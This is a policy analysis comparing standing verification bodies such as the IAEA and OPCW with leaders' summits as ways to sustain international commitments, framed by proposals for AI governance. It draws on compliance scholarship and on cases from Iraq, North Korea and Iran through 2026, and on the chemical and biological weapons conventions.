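# Standing verification bodies and leaders' summits as ways to sustain international AI commitments

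## What standing bodies and summits do, and how to tell whether a commitment lasts

Governments that make an international commitment have to decide who will look after it once negotiations end. Some set up a standing body, an organisation with a continuing mandate and its own staff and budget, which works between meetings of governments. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Others rely on a summit process, a series of meetings at which heads of state or government, or their ministers, issue declarations and pledges. Follow-up on a declaration has to wait for the next meeting, which happens only if someone wants to hold it.

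Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the choice between standing bodies and summits a practical one. In November 2023 governments at the first global AI summit recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm" from advanced systems. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI. Older fields such as arms control, trade and the environment have tried both forms, and their record may show whether commitments last longer and are better kept under a standing body. It is harder to tell whether the body is the reason, because states may accept inspectors mainly in agreements they already meant to keep.

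### The jobs involved in sustaining a commitment

"Sustaining a commitment" runs several jobs together. Somebody has to decide what governments work on next, and somebody has to say what a rule means when two parties read it differently. Monitoring is collecting information on what a party does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps a stated commitment. Enforcement means imposing a cost on a party in breach. Ministers also have to stay interested, or their officials will drift to other work. The usual division of labour, with plenty of exceptions, looks like this:

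| Job | Standing body | Summit process |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Drafts papers and proposals | Leaders choose the priorities |
| Interpreting the rule | Common, where the treaty grants the power | Rare; loose wording often stays loose |
| Monitoring | Core work | Mostly reports by the members themselves |
| Verification | Some bodies, through inspectors | Very rare |
| Enforcement | Weak; refers the case to governments | Leaders hold the means but may not use them |
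| Keeping political attention | Steady and low | High at the meeting, low in between |

A treaty body's power to interpret the treaty gets less notice than inspection and probably deserves more. Circumstances change, and formal amendment is slow because it requires ratification, where a dissatisfied party can block it. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) describe how treaty lawyers avoid this process by giving a treaty body the power to interpret the treaty, or by putting technical detail in an annex that the parties can change by vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used interpretation to settle whether it could make its lending depend on a borrower's economic performance.

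Many arrangements combine features of summits and standing bodies. A summit process may have a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and follows up decisions but may have no power to verify anything. Inspectorates, in turn, depend on governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on those weapons, relies largely on its members and the UN Security Council for enforcement, as Wasil notes. Countries can also verify compliance without an inspectorate, so evidence that verification works does not necessarily show that standing bodies work. Under SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and both promised not to obstruct this monitoring by deliberate concealment.

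### Three measures of success

A commitment is durable if it is still in force, and the parties still keep it, years after governments made it and after the leaders who made it have left office. A durable commitment may still have changed the parties' behaviour very little, compared with what they would have done without it.

A commitment can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The first treaty on oil pollution from tankers, signed in 1954, was in force but badly kept, and governments were continually dissatisfied with shippers' compliance until they revised the rules in 1978. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

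Keeping a commitment is also a matter of degree. The average driver on American interstate highways goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly allow it. Chayes and Chayes think parties to a treaty similarly tolerate some deviation, and that the amount depends on what is at stake and changes over time.

Changed behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Researchers have tried to estimate the change statistically. Their main difficulty is the selection effect, which means that states tend to join agreements whose terms they would have followed anyway. This makes an agreement look more effective than it is.

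### When cheating pays

Suppose a government is considering a secret breach. Let g be its gain from cheating, p the chance that others detect the breach, and L the loss it suffers if they do. Cheating pays unless

p × L > g

Economists reason about crime in the same way. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources for something else.

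If the gain from cheating (g) is 10 and the loss when caught (L) is 40, in the same unit, the expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection (p) is 25%. Deterrence therefore needs a chance above 25%. At 20%, the cheat expects to lose 8 and comes out 2 ahead. If L is only 8, the cheat comes out 2 ahead even when detection is certain, so better inspection alone cannot deter cheating.

Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND, that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. The possible consequences he considered were the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have held with no agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He wrote a year later that "detecting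 violations is not enough," in an article quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

A standing body can raise p. It can also shorten the delay before detection, which matters more than the simple formula implies. Suppose the gain of 10 builds up at 1 a month for ten months, and inspectors who catch the breach stop it after three months. A cheat who is caught then keeps 3 instead of 10. With L at 8, even certain detection failed to deter before, but now any detection chance above two-thirds is enough. With L at 40, the threshold falls only from 25% to about 21%. Early detection therefore helps most where punishment is weak, as it often is in international agreements.

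A single figure for p does not distinguish between declared and undeclared activity. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims from establishing that nobody is running a hidden data centre. Inspectors might be very good at the first task and still have little chance of catching a state that builds somewhere else. If a state turns inspectors away, that is some evidence against it. Baker and colleagues note that the parties can presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, or define the refusal as a violation.

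Inspectors mostly lack the leverage to enforce commitments themselves. The IAEA inspects, evaluates evidence and reports, but according to Wasil it has no authority to punish. In Iran's case, the pressure came from sanctions after the matter reached the Security Council. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges as a member in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A few bodies have more leverage than most inspectorates because they control something members badly want, as the IMF does when it withholds money.

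All of this assumes that a government is a single calculating actor that intends to cheat. The main dispute in the classic literature on compliance is over how often this is true.

### Management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties because they have calculated that it pays. Governments spend years shaping a treaty to their interests, then hand it to bureaucracies that habitually follow the rules rather than keep recalculating whether compliance pays. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals concerned. The parties set up an expert group,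 which recognised that most of the non-reporters were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Threats would have done little for these countries, but a standing body can organise the help they need.

For harder cases they recommend persistent argument. The suspected state has to give reasons, others rebut them, and eventually it must either comply or openly break the rule. Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow called it a space-tracking station for years before it admitted the breach and agreed to remove it, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

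The evidence for this management view is only suggestive. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they defend the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. To support their claim that wilful breach is rare, they cite "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and a survey in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases, in two hundred years of American history, of serious doubt about whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

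Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this alone does not show that treaties change what states do. They imagine a school-board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends concerts there and in a neighbouring district that made no such cut, hears equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

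A deeper commitment raises g, so L has to rise too. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100% agree on a cut, and each punishes cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. Sustaining a 5% cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

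They find the same pattern in real agreements. SALT II, the second US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so it was easy to keep. In trade, penalties got stronger as commitments got deeper. The old trade regime used formal sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless all members object.

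Their case also has gaps. They concede that arms treaties from the late cold war and just after made deep cuts without enforcement provisions (one reduced strategic warheads by about 40%). They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have differed less from what would have happened anyway. That may be true, but it makes their argument depend heavily on a baseline that nobody can observe. Causation in the trade example could also run the other way, with governments accepting penalties because they had already decided on deeper cuts.

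Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. Up to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge on a voyage, which was hard to check at sea, and by the figures that Downs and colleagues cite, discharges ran from three to thirty times the limit. The UN's shipping organisation then required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which officials can see in port, and compliance came close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes credit the organisation with giving governments a forum where they could keep negotiating until they had a better rule. Downs and colleagues point to the penalty, since port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the chance of being caught (p) and the loss from being caught (L) rose together, the case cannot show which of them raised compliance. It does show that a standing body is not sufficient,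 because one was in place for most of the failure as well as for the success.

Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance, and Sustainable Development*, argue that appeals to incentives and appeals to norms improve compliance more together than either does alone. Help and clear rules may be enough for a commitment that requires little of states. The enforcement view applies when states would gain a lot by breaking a commitment.

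### The case for summits

Formal treaty-making is slow. The UN Environment Programme convened the first conference on the ozone layer in 1977, and governments took eight years to adopt a convention, which contained no substantive obligations. Negotiations on the law of the sea ran for more than a decade before a new American administration found the result unacceptable. Leaders can issue a declaration at one meeting and skip ratification. The text will usually be looser than a treaty and often not legally binding, but it can still have an effect. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions for Eastern Europe, was not binding, yet Chayes and Chayes count human rights agreements of this kind as an important catalyst of the revolutions there in the 1980s.

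Leaders can also settle disputes between their own government's agencies, whereas the head of an international body can only write to those agencies. The American position for the ozone convention needed clearance from the departments of commerce and energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others. When such agencies disagree, the president can overrule them.

Leaders can also make deals across issues, whereas a treaty body usually covers one subject. The United States tied the Krasnoyarsk radar to progress on future arms agreements, and the two governments discussed it repeatedly, sometimes at the highest level. Downs and colleagues count such linkage among the ways states enforce agreements without a central authority. In the inequality, leaders control much of L, including trade, aid and the prospect of the next agreement. Inspectors who find a breach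 depend on leaders to use it.

The weakness of summits is that they depend on the attention of particular leaders. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, quoted by Chayes and Chayes, wrote that for most of their first decade the meetings of the old trade regime resembled a reunion of the officials who had drafted it, many of whom would have taken its failure personally. Leaders leave office, and their successors have no such personal stake in a declaration. A standing body keeps working through a change of government, though it cannot save an agreement that the new government rejects. The nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in 2016 with extensive IAEA inspections, but the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president. The inspectors could report on what Iran was doing, but they could not make the United States keep its side of the deal.

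## Nuclear safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The inspectors in Iran worked within a system that governments had been building since the 1950s. The IAEA's statute took effect in 1957 and allowed the agency to inspect nuclear activities, but it required almost no states to admit inspectors. At first the agency checked only the reactors and material that a state put forward, usually because the country supplying them had insisted. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model agreement for these comprehensive inspections in 1971, fourteen years after the statute took effect. Governments did not agree on a stronger version until 26 years later, after a bad failure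 in Iraq.

### From the agreement to the Security Council

Safeguards are the technical measures the agency uses to verify that a state is keeping its commitments, and what they cover depends on the agreement the state has signed. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this includes material that the state should have declared but did not. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of specified items. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) each offer a list of facilities, and the agency picks some of them to inspect, but safeguards do not cover their arsenals.

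Once a comprehensive agreement is in force, the state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors check each building against its design, because an undeclared exit could be used to remove material.

Most of the routine work is bookkeeping. For each accounting area the operator reports the stock and every movement in or out, and from time to time staff count what is physically there. Any gap is the material unaccounted for:

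material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can check finished fuel assemblies mostly by counting them. Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to check, because measurement error means that the measured amount of material almost never matches the records exactly. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times what the agency regards as enough for a bomb. A state could take small amounts over many months and hide the loss within the measurement error.

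The agency relies on seals and cameras between inspections. An intact seal shows nobody has opened a container since an inspector last checked its contents, and camera footage shows whether anybody moved it. Inspectors can therefore skip much of the remeasuring. If the seals break or the cameras stop, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and has to establish the inventory again, partly from the state's own records.

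On site, inspectors count items, measure a sample of them and check for deception. A state might substitute dummy fuel assemblies for real ones, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories test for microscopic particles of uranium and its level of enrichment. The particles are very hard to clean up, so inspectors can find evidence against a declaration years after the work stopped.

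Analysts then combine these results with satellite images and other information about the country as a whole. They map the plausible routes to a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. In one route from the glossary, the state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the product into metal at a hidden site. The agency needs to detect only one of these steps to expose the whole route.

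Each year the agency draws conclusions about the states it inspects. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, it ordinarily concludes that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, including any it did not declare. Only states that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, the stronger agreement of 1997, can receive the broader conclusion. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted 75 states that have received it and another 63 that have both agreements in force but are still being evaluated.

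If the evidence points to a breach, the director general reports it to the 35-government Board. If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the statute requires it to tell all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, and the General Conference of all member states can suspend a member's privileges. Both are small penalties for a state that wants a bomb. The Security Council decides on sanctions, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

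### How much material, and how soon

The agency sets its goals in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3–5% uranium-235, the agency classifies uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, and bomb makers prefer about 90%.

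| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspections have to be frequent enough to catch a diversion before the state can finish a weapon, so inspectors check the most dangerous material most often. The goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the Board.

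Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they pick items at random. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty five of them and refill them with something else. If N is the number of containers, D the number falsified and n the number inspected, the chance of finding at least one fake is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 inspections, all five fakes have to be among the 80 containers that nobody opens. The chance of that is 80/100 for the first fake, 79/99 for the second, and so on:

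(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

So the inspectors have about a 68% chance of finding at least one fake. Under the deterrence inequality p × L > g, this deters any state whose gain from the diversion is less than about two-thirds of its loss if caught. The inspectors would need to check 37 containers for a 90% chance and 45 for 95%.

The state could also take half the plutonium from each of ten containers. The same 20 inspections would then include at least one of the ten about 90% of the time, but a half-empty container is harder to recognise than an empty one, so the inspectors need better instruments. The calculation assumes that they spot every fake they open and that the operator cannot guess which containers they will choose. It also covers only the 100 declared containers, so this method cannot detect plutonium in a building that the state never mentioned.

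### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq exploited the IAEA's focus on declared facilities. It had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site. The agency could request special inspections of undeclared places but did not do so in Iraq. Inspectors went to agreed points in declared buildings, out of habit and because member governments preferred it.

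The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and let the agency's inspectors go anywhere. A special UN commission and foreign intelligence services helped the inspectors. In June the inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found documents on weapon design, and when they refused to hand them back, Iraqi guards held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. They also learned that Iraq, after invading Kuwait in 1990, had started a crash plan to take highly enriched uranium out of safeguarded reactor fuel. By early 1994 the agency had removed the weapons-usable material from the country.

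In response to the discoveries, the agency began a reform in 1993, Programme 93+2, to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which states supplied in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Under the protocol, a state reports on much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines and related research, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. The agency also asked states to send designs of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, states normally sent them no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

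Each state decides whether to accept the protocol, so the reform had the least force in the states where the agency might most need it. It is still fair to say that the agency learned, and as a body with permanent staff it was able to carry the reform through over six years. But what it learned came from access that Iraq granted only after a military defeat.

Iraq also shows that powerful governments can reject inspectors' findings even when those findings are correct. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The American-led search that followed concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

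### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It had not joined the NPT, so inspectors had no right to enter the plant that enriched the uranium, and the agency never detected the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. His government dismantled the weapons, joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium without mentioning that it came from bombs. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons in March 1993.

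The agency then had to check whether the government had kept anything back. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, and compared that with what they could measure. They also visited the former weapons sites. They found no reason to doubt the declaration.

South Africa is a nearly pure case of the selection effect, since it had decided to disarm before any inspector arrived. The inspectors did not cause that decision, but they made it believable to others, which has some value for a government that has already lied about its weapons.

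North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off a safeguards agreement until 1992. In its first declaration, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But the IAEA's swipe and waste samples pointed to several operations over at least three years. American satellite images also showed two sites, apparently waste stores, that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

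Inspectors had detected a false declaration in less than a year, from gram quantities of nuclear material and with methods the agency had only recently adopted. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and the Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea then suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The arrangement, in which leaders provided the incentive and a standing body did the monitoring, held for eight years. It collapsed under a new American president, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme that the inspectors at the frozen plants could not see. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled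 the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, until North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

### Iran up to the June 2025 strikes

The agency had outside help in discovering Iran's secret enrichment programme. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers, and an exile group made the plant at Natanz public in 2002. Inspectors then investigated, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The sanctions that followed helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran kept enrichment to 3.67% under the deal and began to apply the Additional Protocol in January 2016.

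Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States left the deal in 2018, then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol, which ended short-notice visits beyond its declared facilities. It had applied the protocol once before, from December 2003 to February 2006, and stopped when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran has never brought the protocol into force, and inspectors have had the powers it grants for a little over seven of the more than twenty years since Iran first applied it.

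Even so, inspectors went on to find traces of uranium at places that Iran had not declared. *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), published on the US Institute of Peace's website The Iran Primer, says that the investigation into these traces began in 2018 and first covered three locations, and that by June 2024 Iran had still not explained the traces at two of them. Western officials suspect that the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while Iran says that its programme has always been peaceful. If the officials are right, swipe samples exposed the weapons programme more than fifteen years after it ended.

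The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at that point, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the stock.

### Access to Iran since the strikes

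The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its staff for safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors regained some access under an agreement that Iran and the agency signed in Cairo in September. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told Reuters in January 2026 that inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attacks had missed (Israel National News, *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*). They had not seen the main bombed sites, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, where the agency had last located the enriched uranium.

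By then Iran had cancelled the Cairo agreement, and Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Warns US, E3 Against New IAEA Resolution* reports that the sanctions came back into force on 28 September 2025. The deal reversed the usual effect of the veto by restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Russia and China could not block the return, although they called it invalid. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

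The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its work there. Grossi reported to the Board in June that inspectors had since visited one site, the Bushehr power plant, and that he could give no information about how much enriched uranium Iran now had or where it was (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). In early February, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

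The agency does not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Iran agreed to an immediate inspection, but the attacks prevented it. In 2021, Iran had stopped following the rule that requires states to provide design information early. If Iran had still been following it, the agency would have received the plans when Iran decided to build.

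Donald Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of the agency's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The two countries were to settle the fate of the enriched stockpile in a final agreement, with on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as one of the methods. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

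On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, Reuters). Twenty-three governments voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The Philadelphia Inquirer judged new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October. Iran refused them access everywhere else, and the agency said in its report of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency lacked the information to judge, and it has not claimed that Iran is building a bomb. In late October, Grossi told the Security Council that his staff had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025.

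Iran's conditions have since hardened. Two days after the November report, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over and Iran's demands are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suggested that the agency probably wanted access to show how well American weapons had worked. This suggestion is self-serving, but inspecting a bombed tunnel would produce information that an attacker could use. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has also said that the agency must condemn the strikes before it can demand inspections, as quoted in Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

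### Whether the agency failed

Critics are right that the agency failed in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors missed a large programme, part of it on a site they visited regularly. The usual defence of the agency is that its job is to detect breaches, and that governments fail to enforce the rules. This fits North Korea well. It also fits Iran between 2003 and 2025, when inspectors documented the breaches and the main dispute was over what to do about them.

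The defence works less well for Iran since the strikes, because inspectors cannot detect much without access, and only governments can make a state grant it. Pressure has sometimes reduced that access. Iran cut back cooperation after the Board reported it in 2006, after the American exit from the nuclear deal, and after UN sanctions returned in 2025. Iran may have wanted a pretext each time, but a penalty that raises the loss from cheating (L) may still lower the chance of catching the next breach (p). Military attack is the extreme case, since the strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the agency's knowledge of a stockpile that its inspectors had measured almost to the last kilogram.

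The agency's Board is itself made up of governments. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took fifteen months to make the report that the statute requires. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the occasions on which the Board postponed the report, each time to let Iran change course. It says of the inspectors, "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." The four governments had an interest in blaming delay, and one of them had bombed Iran twice, but the sequence of Board meetings supports them on this point. Member governments can slow a standing body from within, long before anyone uses a veto in the Security Council.

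Lack of money explains the IAEA's safeguards failures less well than lack of authority and access. The agency employs around 2,500 people, whose work ranges from reactor safety and medicine to nuclear security. Its safeguards department has more than 800 of them and a regular budget of very roughly €150 million a year, well under €1 million for each state it covers. Inspectors carried out over 3,000 inspections at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency complains in a brochure that funding has not kept pace with demand. A bigger budget would buy larger samples and more frequent visits, but it would not have helped much in the worst episodes. In Iraq, inspectors lacked authority and were not in the habit of using what they had, and in North Korea and Iran they were denied access.

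The agency's record on durability is better than the headlines about Iran might suggest. The memorandum between the two presidents lasted three weeks, whereas Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974, through a revolution, a long war with Iraq and two bombing campaigns. Iran is plainly not complying with most of the agreement at present, but it has not renounced it. In November 2026 its foreign ministry still claimed that Iran was meeting its obligations under the agency's rules, and inspectors could still visit Bushehr. North Korea has not allowed agency inspectors into any site since 2009.

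## Chemical and biological weapons, one ban with inspectors and one without

The IAEA's record has no obvious comparison, because nobody has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with the same treaty but no inspectors. Chemical and biological weapons allow a closer comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon for every member, great powers included, and nearly every country belongs to both. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the OPCW in The Hague.

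| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | 4 |
| Annual budget | About $91 million | Roughly $2 million |
| Declarations | Compulsory | Annual returns, which about half of members send |
| Inspections | Routine, or on a member's challenge | None |

### How the chemical inspectorate works

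A state that joins the chemical treaty has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plants that made them. It then destroys both while OPCW inspectors watch. Every year it also declares part of its civilian chemical industry, because many weapon ingredients have ordinary uses.

The treaty sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors can also visit large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some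 of these plants could switch to making weapons.

On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, and about 5,000 plants were subject to them. It visits riskier plants more often, but random selection would have given each plant about a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 40% chance over ten years. A government that wanted to cheat would probably avoid declared plants.

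The treaty addresses hidden sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate the perimeter, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

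No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser has to present its evidence, which may give away an intelligence source, and 108 hours is long enough to empty a small laboratory. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also face a demand for an inspection in return. Even the United States, which pushed for inspections "anywhere, anytime" in the 1980s, later passed a law that lets its president turn inspectors away on national security grounds. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* notes that states have also hesitated to use challenge inspections after alleged attacks, and that in Syria they set up special investigations instead. Because no state uses challenge inspections, the power to demand one does little to raise the chance of detection (p).

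### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The treaty gave them until April 2007 to destroy it all, with one possible extension to April 2012, and both countries missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained anywhere.

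Other members mostly treated the eleven-year overrun as a problem of capacity. The weapons were dangerous to handle, people living near the American sites fought plans to burn them, and Russia was short of money. In 2011 members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the late states continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. The United States also spent about $1 billion on a Russian destruction plant. The management view of compliance is most convincing here, because penalties would not have built the plants any sooner.

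It is less clear how much of the destruction to credit to the treaty. In 1985, eight years before governments signed the convention, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile, so the result partly reflects that countries already planning to disarm joined. The inspectors' distinct contribution was to let each side see that the other's weapons were gone. Their finding covered only declared weapons, though, and by 2023 they had known for years that Syria's declaration was false.

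### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. The US secretary of state and the Russian foreign minister then agreed a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention to ward off the airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried them out of the country during its civil war. Other states then destroyed them. OPCW inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

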